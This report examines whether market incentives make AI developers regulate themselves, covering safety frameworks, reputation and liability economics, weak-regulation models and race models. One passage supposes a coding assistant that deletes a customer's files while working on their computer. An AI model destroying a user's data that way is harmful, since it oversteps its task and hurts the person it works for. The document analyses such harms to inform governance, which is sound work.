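# Whether market incentives produce effective self-regulation by AI developers

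## What self-regulation means and when a market could reward it

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes its own rules on safety or conduct, monitors its own compliance and enforces the rules itself. Advertisers, toy makers and stockbrokers have long worked this way. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do too. They largely decide for themselves which dangers to test a model for, what protections it needs and when to release it to customers. They also compete for customers, capital and a small pool of researchers.

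Competition can push AI developers toward self-regulation or away from it. A developer that sells unsafe products may lose business, which gives it a reason to police itself, but it may also lose business if it takes longer to release them. Some of the people its models could hurt are also not its customers.

### One company, an industry, and the state

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is self-regulation by a single company. Anthropic (2026) calls it a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The company tests its own models against the policy and decides when to revise it. It published the first version in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

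The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer-protection schemes, defines industry self-regulation as groups of firms agreeing to follow a set of rules for their conduct. The AI example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety practices. Assessments of self-regulation depend partly on how broadly it is defined. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, rates self-regulation the weakest of four regulatory settings, in part because some technical checks mean little without a trusted outsider to certify them. But its definition excludes industry groups that set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories, and the paper acknowledges that including them could raise the rating.

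Under co-regulation, a government supervises companies' own rules or backs them with legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide most of its content. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a campaign group. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS, found that US states enacted the modest proposals that mirrored industry practice, while the stricter ones failed. Pledges that companies make at a government's request, such as the 2023 White House commitments and the White House accord of September 2026, are still self-regulation as long as breaking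 them carries no legal penalty.

### Who can make a developer pay

A market incentive is a gain or loss that a company can expect from the people it deals or competes with, depending on how it behaves. Customers are the obvious source. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes the textbook case, in which buyers know how safe products are and care about it. They avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, so companies invest in safety to protect their revenue.

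Investors can refuse capital or demand a higher return. Insurers can raise premiums, require safeguards or decline cover, but an insurer that excludes AI from its policies can no longer reward a careful developer with a lower premium. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports growing concern that AI risks go well beyond what insurers anticipated when they wrote most companies' policies.

Askell and colleagues treat liability law as a separate incentive from market forces because courts are public institutions. But private claimants bring the lawsuits, and a large award of damages soon affects insurance premiums and share prices, so courts are one of the ways harm becomes a cost to developers.

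Staff matter more in AI than in most industries because skilled researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards, and he calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top". This is the recollection of an interested party who gives no count of cases, but the mechanism is plausible. The last route is through rivals, who can raise standards by copying a careful company's practices or lower them by taking its customers while it is being careful. Amodei grants that the downward race is "very real".

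According to the OECD, industries have frequently started self-regulatory schemes to head off legislation. This motive is easy to mistake for market pressure. In 2010 the US telecommunications regulator proposed a rule against surprise phone bills, then put it on hold once the wireless industry's trade association revised its own code. Such a scheme may work well, but the regulator deserves at least part of the credit.

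### Four links between harm and restraint

For a market to discipline safety, four things must all be true:

1. The harm falls on someone who can impose a cost on the developer.
2. That person can see the harm and trace it to the developer.
3. The cost exceeds what the developer gains from speed.
4. Whoever decides on release feels the cost.

Banking offers a precedent. In *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech given as head of the Bank for International Settlements, Crockett (2001) argued that markets restrain banks' risk-taking only if participants have enough information, the ability to process it correctly, the right incentives and some mechanism for acting. His argument concerns people who stand to lose money they have put into a bank. But the person an AI model harms may have no dealings with the developer, so the chain has to start with who that person is.

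Even paying customers have trouble seeing an AI system's risks and tracing harm to its source. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of an AI system to an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the aviation software. Developers also struggle to predict how their models will fail. Buyers can wait to learn from accidents, but that is a poor method when one accident could be irreversible. Crockett also observed that markets are fairly good at ranking institutions by risk but much worse at pricing a danger common to all of them. If the same holds for AI, customers will learn which of two assistants is more reliable long before markets price a hazard that both share.

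The comparison between cost and speed is simple arithmetic. Let *D* be what a delay costs the developer, *q* the amount by which the extra safety work lowers the probability of a bad failure, *t* the share of such failures that people trace back to the developer, and *L* the loss it then suffers. On commercial grounds alone, the delay is worth it if

*q* × *t* × *L* > *D*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of further testing costs $50 million in sales and cuts the probability of failure by one percentage point. If every failure is traced to the developer, the month pays for itself only when a failure would cost the developer more than $5 billion. If only half are traced, the threshold rises to $10 billion. Askell and colleagues note that *L* also has a ceiling, because a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it has little commercial reason to distinguish a disaster that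 would bankrupt it from one ten times worse.

*D* can be large. Early release can bring a head start in hiring and customers who find it hard to switch later. Safeguards also cost money to run. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the first-mover advantage is an assumption. Askell and colleagues note that companies arriving second often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which weakens the pressure to hurry. Companies also sometimes accept the disadvantages of waiting. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

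The last link is between the company's incentives and those of the people inside it. Crockett complained that in finance, fees were paid up front and bonuses were tied to the volume of business, so people were rewarded for taking a risk before anyone knew how it would turn out. An AI executive whose standing depends on launching this quarter is in much the same position, even if a bad launch would hurt the company.

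### A deleted folder and a hacked hospital

Suppose a coding assistant, a model that writes and runs software on a customer's computer, deletes the customer's files. The person harmed is the one who pays the subscription. The files are visibly gone, and the assistant's log will usually show the command that removed them, although the developer might answer that the customer gave the assistant too much access. The developer loses little from one cancelled subscription but much more from a fault that affects thousands of customers, particularly if a rival's assistant does the same work without it. The head of the product sees the cancellations within weeks. These conditions for market discipline are all met reasonably well, and learning from accidents is tolerable here because most victims can restore a backup. We could expect a market to reward care in this case, up to the point where customers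 would rather have a faster assistant that occasionally makes mistakes.

Now suppose that a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The criminal is the developer's customer and has no reason to leave, while the hospital isn't a customer and has no business to withdraw. The hospital knows that someone attacked it, but probably not whether the attacker used an AI model, or which developer made it. Unless a court holds the developer responsible, the developer may lose almost nothing. Askell and colleagues describe the law on who pays for harms of this general kind as uncertain, and any judgment would come years after the release. In this case the first link in the chain fails, and the later links are weak too.

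Economists call the hospital's loss an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to the sale and so is missing from the price. Some dangers to bystanders also threaten the buyer, which gives buyers a reason to demand safer products. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger drivers as well as pedestrians, so buyers who insist on good brakes protect both. Customers have no similar reason to demand a safeguard that stops a model from helping attackers. Honest customers gain little from it directly and may find it a nuisance when it blocks legitimate security work.

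Other people can sometimes act in the hospital's place, even if the victim is not a customer. Employees may object to what their company's model does to strangers, and an insurer that covers the developer against lawsuits could lose money. In both cases, someone has to find out what happened. Employees must also care enough to object, and the insurer has a stake only if liability law covers the harm.

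Competitors might also care about one another's safety, since a disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. But this shared interest also creates a free-rider problem. Each developer benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it has paid for its own precautions, so each is tempted to leave the spending to the others. The OECD lists free-riding among the standard weaknesses of industry schemes, because a firm that stays outside avoids the expense of compliance and still benefits if the scheme prevents legislation.

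### How a safety framework is meant to hold back a release

AI developers regulate themselves mainly through safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards must be in place if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such a framework.

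In outline, a developer works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which that harm becomes realistic, and tests the model against it, usually before release and at intervals during training. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model well below the threshold can be released with ordinary protections. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer can't release it until it has tightened security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model) and added stronger barriers to keep users from exploiting the dangerous skill.

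Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 until February 2026, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the existing thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold but the company had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" capability level, and during development as well for those at its "Critical" level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards.

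METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in only eight. A more basic weakness is that the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the policy. Such a policy is not a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A builder makes a credible commitment by agreeing to pay the client for every week of delay. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company was free to amend its own policy, and by Gallagher's account it dropped the core of that promise in February 2026.

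### Three meanings of "effective"

People who call self-regulation effective may mean that companies have adopted rules, that they follow those rules, or that doing so reduces harm. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of the others.

Adoption is the easiest to establish, because anyone can count published documents. METR's twelve frameworks are evidence only of adoption. To learn what the companies had committed to do, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same number of frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but judged that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement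 of who decides.

Adopting rules does not show that companies keep them, so someone has to check. British payday lenders, who make small short-term loans at high interest, adopted industry standards in 2012. The following year a government department surveyed their customers and found, in the OECD's summary, that the lenders had not fully abided by the standards. AI companies have often done this checking themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed several lapses under its own policy, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but the judgment that they posed minimal risk was also its own.

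Harm is the hardest to measure. A company can follow a rule that is too weak to prevent much harm, and Gallagher warns that auditing adds nothing when the standards are hollow. Harm can also fall for other reasons, such as better defences by victims. For small, frequent harms, a researcher could in principle compare deleted files per thousand customers before and after a rule took effect. That comparison doesn't work for catastrophes, because a few years without one could be due to either good safeguards or luck.

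## Economic models of reputation, liability and voluntary restraint

A market rewards safety only if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, even when the customers themselves are at risk. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how badly a market can fail when they can't. Later economists worked out when the prospect of repeat business or a lawsuit makes up for the buyer's ignorance. They studied ordinary consumer goods and accidents, but their models also imply fairly definite answers about which AI harms a developer has a commercial reason to prevent.

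### Paying for quality that buyers cannot see

Akerlof's example is the used car. The owner knows whether the car is any good and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and buyers will pay only $5,625. The same thing happens at every price, so in the model no one sells a car.

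The AI market has not collapsed like the used-car market in Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", because customers can judge for themselves much of what a model does. The problem Akerlof describes is limited to what they can't judge, such as whether the developer spent an extra month looking for dangerous behaviour. A developer that did gets the same price as a rival that didn't. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by their average quality, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to let the others pay for it.

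His remedies include guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate, because they know whose products to avoid next time. The large AI developers all have well-known names, so whether market incentives restrain them depends heavily on how well this threat works.

### The reputation condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether the threat of losing future sales could keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. In their model, once a seller cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never come back. Even this threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because a seller that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when they stop. It does better by selling shoddy goods once at the full price. Customers therefore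 have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money".

Shapiro (1980) calculated how large the premium must be in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (published as a journal article in 1983). In a simple version of the calculation, let *D* now stand for what a seller saves each period by making its product less safe than promised, *r* for the rate at which it discounts future profits, *d* for the chance per period that customers detect the cheating and stop buying for good, and *m* for the profit margin on the safe product.

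Cheating for one period gains the seller *D*. With probability *d*, it also costs the seller every later profit. An income of *m* per period, starting next period, is worth *m*/*r* today. Honesty therefore pays if

*d* × *m*/*r* ≥ *D*, or equivalently *m* ≥ *rD*/*d*.

Shapiro's own assumptions are slightly less strict, since a seller can regain its reputation once customers see better quality again, but the required margin has the same form.

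Suppose the safety work costs 20 (*D*) and the discount rate is 10% (*r*). If customers always detect cheating, a margin of 2 is enough to keep the seller honest. If they detect it half the time, the margin must be 4, and if they detect it 5% of the time, it must be 40. In that last case, the price has to cover 20 for the safety work and another 40 to make sure the seller does it. Whenever the chance of detection is lower than the discount rate, the margin costs customers more than the safety work.

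Slow detection has a similar effect. Shapiro shows that a lag before buyers learn the truth works like a higher discount rate. With the same figures, if buyers always discover cheating but take five periods instead of one, the margin rises from 2 to about 12. Buyers may decide that safety isn't worth this much. Klein and Leffler accept that the premium can exceed what buyers gain from better quality, in which case sellers supply only the quality that buyers can check before they pay.

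### Rare, severe and untraceable AI harms

Reputation should work well against a fault like the coding assistant that deletes files, because *d* is high and a modest margin is enough.

Rare harms are much harder to prevent this way. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, and that only the disaster would reveal the omission. With *D* and *r* as before, the required margin is 2,000, which is a hundred times the cost of the safeguard and more than any plausible customer would pay.

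The formula does not include the severity of the harm. A worse disaster is more likely to make the news and drive customers away, which raises *d* up to a point, but the seller can't lose more than its future profits.

If nobody can trace a harm to its source, *d* is close to zero and no margin is high enough. The same is true when people can trace a harm but customers don't mind it, as with the hospital break-in, because *d* counts only the discoveries that cost the seller its sales.

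Klein and Leffler add that customers have to know who made the product. If they can't identify the maker of a bad product, the lost sales fall on the whole industry, and each company again has a reason to cut quality. Customers could easily be unable to identify an AI developer when its model runs inside another company's app.

Reputation also restrains a seller only if it expects future sales. If everyone knows which period will be a company's last, the company will cheat in that period. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality then, so the company has no future sales to protect in the period before and will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date avoids the problem. AI developers have no fixed end date, but a developer that expects the next two years to decide which companies survive, as some models of AI racing assume, has little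 reason to protect its sales in year five. Expected growth strengthens the incentive to maintain quality. Klein and Leffler find that a growing company needs a smaller price premium to deter it from cheating because it has more future sales to lose, and this should apply to AI developers whose revenue is rising quickly.

Buyers in the basic model also know what honest production costs, so they treat a suspiciously low price as a warning. AI customers would find this difficult because they can't tell from a low price whether a developer engineered its AI model better or skipped safety work.

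By the same formula, inspections with an even chance of finding the missing safeguard each year would reduce the required margin from 2,000 to about 4, without waiting for a disaster. A legal minimum standard would also reduce the margin, because it limits how much a seller can save by cheating. If the law enforced half of the safety work, *D* would fall from 20 to 10 and every margin above would halve. Shapiro recognises that such a standard hurts customers who would have preferred a cheaper and worse product. Still, the result is a good argument against treating regulation and reputation as alternatives, since a legal minimum makes it cheaper for customers to sustain quality above it.

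### When damages exceed a company's assets

Liability law can cover harms that customers ignore, because victims can sue even if they never bought anything from the company. But a court can take only what a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls parties "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay what they legally owe, and notes that firms as well as individuals can be judgment proof.

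Suppose, again with invented figures, that a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage and that the developer has assets of $20 billion. A precaution costing $300 million would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage, so society should want it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, but this developer can lose no more than its $20 billion. The precaution therefore cuts its expected bill only from $400 million to $200 million, which is less than the precaution costs. On financial grounds, the developer would skip it unless it had at least $30 billion to lose.

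A negligence rule might work better. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court would have required this precaution, a developer that takes it avoids the whole $400 million bill and is better off. Economists disagree about how general this advantage is. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that negligence produces more care under Shavell's assumption that precautions do not cost money, but that strict liability produces more when they do. Negligence also requires a court to know what a careful AI developer would have done, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

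Some companies escape liability because no one catches them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for conflating this problem with the inability to pay. The distinction matters for AI because the two problems need different remedies. If courts catch only one culprit in four, they could in principle make that one pay four times the damage. But raising damages has no effect on a company that can't pay even the original sum. A catastrophe that was hard to trace would present both problems, and multiplying the damages would not help because the company couldn't pay them.

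Governments can require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance before they do anything dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that both requirements can lead companies to take better precautions, but may also keep those with few assets out of the activity. Compulsory insurance strengthens companies' incentive to be careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and weakens it when insurers can't. An insurer that can't tell careful AI developers from careless ones has the same problem as the used-car buyer in Akerlof's model, who can't tell good cars from bad.

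### Restraint to head off a law

Companies can have a reason to restrain themselves even without pressure from customers or courts. In 2000 the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled self-regulation as a way to prevent legislation. To win a new law, the public has to put money and effort into organising and campaigning. Companies can act first and offer just enough restraint that the campaign is no longer worth the effort.

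Suppose a law would be worth 30 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost them 10. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 21, the law would add only 9, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid a stricter rule, and the public does slightly better too, with 21 instead of a net 20. But if campaigning costs 25, companies need to offer only a little more than 5. How much companies restrain themselves therefore depends on how credible the threat of a law is, and they can offer very little if the public is disorganised.

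This reasoning fits the US wireless industry's revised code on surprise bills. It is harder to apply to AI because the bargain holds only if the restraint lasts. A factory that installs a filter to avoid a pollution law will probably keep it. An AI developer can quickly rewrite a safety policy after the chance to legislate has passed, and the public would have to campaign for a law again. The free-rider problem applies here too.

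Weak laws might have the same effect as weak promises. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a forum post from June 2026, considers whether modest rules lead to stronger ones or leave people feeling that enough has been done, and concludes that the evidence is unclear.

### One product, two companies

Many AI products have at least two makers, rather than the single maker assumed so far. A general-purpose developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as the clinical-notes application that Laufer describes in Fast Company Middle East. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) examine how each company responds to rules on the other. PNAS published the work in July 2026.

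In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the general-purpose model.
4. The specialist adds more safety or leaves it as it is, and must meet any minimum that applies to the finished product.
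5. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies divide the money as agreed.

Either company can walk away if it expects a loss, in which case both get nothing. In the example that Laufer and colleagues work through, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. With an equal split of revenue, their formulas give these results:

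| Minimum safety required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

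Without regulation, each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the resulting revenue. Each therefore adds only 0.25, although together they would earn more if each added 0.5.

Requiring the specialist to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than the 0.5 it reaches without the rule. Without the rule, if the developer invested nothing in safety, the specialist would add only 0.25 and revenue would halve. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so the developer stops investing and the specialist makes the whole safety investment for almost no profit. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by a quarter at the lower end. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, because a rule backfires only if it is weaker than what the market already achieves.

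Weak rules on the specialist can backfire even if the companies renegotiate their split after they hear the rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any split that gives both companies something, some such rule backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which safety and performance both mattered, and found backfiring under each of three standard bargaining methods.

Rules on both companies can do much better. With minimums of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Mutual promises to do more would not have achieved this. If the developer contributed 0.5 and no rule bound the specialist, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25. It would then earn 0.31, instead of the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise, and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer would expect this and go back to contributing 0.25. A legal minimum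 commits both companies, which makes the specialist's promise believable.

This could explain why some companies call openly for regulation, as Laufer and colleagues suggest, but their model also supports a less flattering explanation. In the table, the developer earns most when a strict rule applies only to the specialist, because the specialist then bears the cost while the developer takes nearly all the gain. A developer that asks lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models may be seeking the same advantage.

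### Which assumptions carry the results

Both results depend on customers paying for safety. In the fuller version of the model, Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs if costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. These conditions exclude cases where safety work makes performance much more expensive. If customers paid nothing for safety, the level of safety without regulation would be zero, and no rule could lower it. A weak rule to protect hospitals from criminals who use AI is therefore much less likely to backfire than a weak rule on reliability, which customers already value. But the hospital rule would add to companies' costs and bring in no revenue, so they would have no commercial reason to welcome it.

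The proof of the commitment result covers only small increases above the unregulated levels, and it assumes that safety and performance neither interfere with each other too much nor reinforce each other too strongly. If investing in one makes the other much cheaper, the market may already encourage enough of both, and further requirements may not raise profits.

The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that companies never gain by breaking the rules. It assumes too that the specialist can add to the safety of the developer's AI model but can't reduce it, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model sometimes damages its safeguards. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, with no competitors, so the paper leaves the effect of competition open. In a real market, a specialist might leave a developer that pushed all the safety work onto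 it, which would make backfiring less likely.

The commitment does not have to come from a government, either. The companies in the model can agree only on a percentage split of the revenue, and Laufer and colleagues note that more detailed contracts might serve them better. A developer and a specialist could write the two minimums into a contract, as long as each could check the other's safety work and a court would enforce it.

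## Models of companies racing to build more capable AI

The model of weak regulation leaves out competition between developers, which economists study with race models. In these models, several companies want to be first to reach some level of capability, caution slows each of them down, and a disaster at any one of them hurts them all. A company can race, developing AI at full speed, or pace, developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up. Customers hardly appear in these models. The only things that might restrain a company are its own stake in avoiding a disaster and the way its rivals react.

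### Winning by taking fewer precautions

The formal argument began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published as a journal article in 2016. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

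A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. For companies, we can read *e* as the share of the prize that the loser does not get.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at

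*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *µ* = 1 and the maximum enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely. A low *µ* is dangerous because skill then counts for little and skipping precautions is almost the only way to get ahead.

The risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader can see how close the runner-up is and gives up as much safety as it needs to stay ahead. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so neither can use the information to respond to the other's move.

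### A prize with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to build AGI first, while safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

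Spreading the same total resources over more companies shifts them toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a company, but the companies still race. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

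Some invented figures show how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every company loses 200 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even a company sure of winning would then expect to lose 20 (60 − 80). But it would expect to lose 80 if it stayed out while its rival went ahead, and only 50 if it joined with an even chance of winning. Even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 50%, it would expect to lose 75, still less than 80. Both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each will build it if it expects the other to.

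Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the danger reverses once the number of companies passes the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies put part of them into safety work. Rationing computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few companies. Policies that can help in some settings include mergers and a cautious public project.

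A company might also slow its rivals by slowing down itself. If it can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a developer can rewrite its own safety framework. Industry-wide rules would avoid this problem. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may support such rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. That would explain why executives who call for a slowdown keep investing in speed.

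### When two companies can hold each other back

Companies in a real race can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this, and finds conditions under which the profit motive alone is enough to keep them restrained.

Each company chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. While the more capable company is above it, both face a hazard, the yearly rate of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

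In the simplest version the hazard above the threshold is a constant, *h*. A company's profit grows at rate *a* for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* for each unit of its rival's, with *a* larger than *b*. It discounts future profits at rate *r*. If both companies pace from the threshold, their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) a year. If both race, profits grow at the full *a* − *b*, but the hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. As multiples of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

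pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

racing: 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). The right-hand side is the extra growth that racing brings.

With the illustrative values *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.06, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.08, racing adds two percentage points to yearly profit growth, so the cutoff is a hazard of 0.02 a year.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which can last |
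|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 20.0 | Racing only |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 10.0 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.03, both companies would rather pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. If they are equally capable and one slows down alone, its rival pulls ahead and determines the hazard. The danger is then as great as before, and the company that slowed down loses profit as it falls behind.

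A company with a lead is in a better position because slowing to the threshold removes the danger until its rival catches up. Each year it does this, it loses half a unit of capability, which reduces its profits by about 5%. If its rival always races, the leader will slow down only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.05 here. When the hazard is between 0.02 and 0.05, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by switching alone. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

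In this middle range, the threat of a permanent race can keep both companies pacing. Each keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race from then on. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The companies can therefore commit credibly to pacing without a contract or a regulator, but each must notice quickly when the other cheats.

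For a pause to occur, the companies must also start close enough to the threshold. At a hazard of 0.03, the formulas imply that two companies level with each other would pause for up to about 3.4 years to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer than that, both would do better to keep racing and accept the risk.

Faster safety research makes AI safer at a given speed of development, and it makes restraint easier to sustain because companies gain less from going faster. If *g* were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.025, and the same hazard of 0.03 would rule out permanent racing by both companies. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at nearly the maximum speed of development.

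### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor risk, until the company deploys them. A company can then race in secret throughout the delay and keep its lead, because a rival that starts racing later at the same top speed can't catch up.

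The more companies gain from pacing, the longer the delay under which they can sustain it. With the same figures as before and a hazard of 0.03, the model's formula gives a limit of a little over six years. At a hazard of 0.021, where pacing is barely better than racing, the limit is about seven months. At 0.05 and above, companies can sustain pacing under any delay. Companies could therefore gain from committing to show their internal progress to an outside evaluator. However, racing remains an equilibrium for every length of delay, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

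*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines companies that can stop but never restart. Beyond some point in the race, a company would want to stop if its rival had. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, then on reaching that point each knows that stopping will make the other stop too, so neither goes further.

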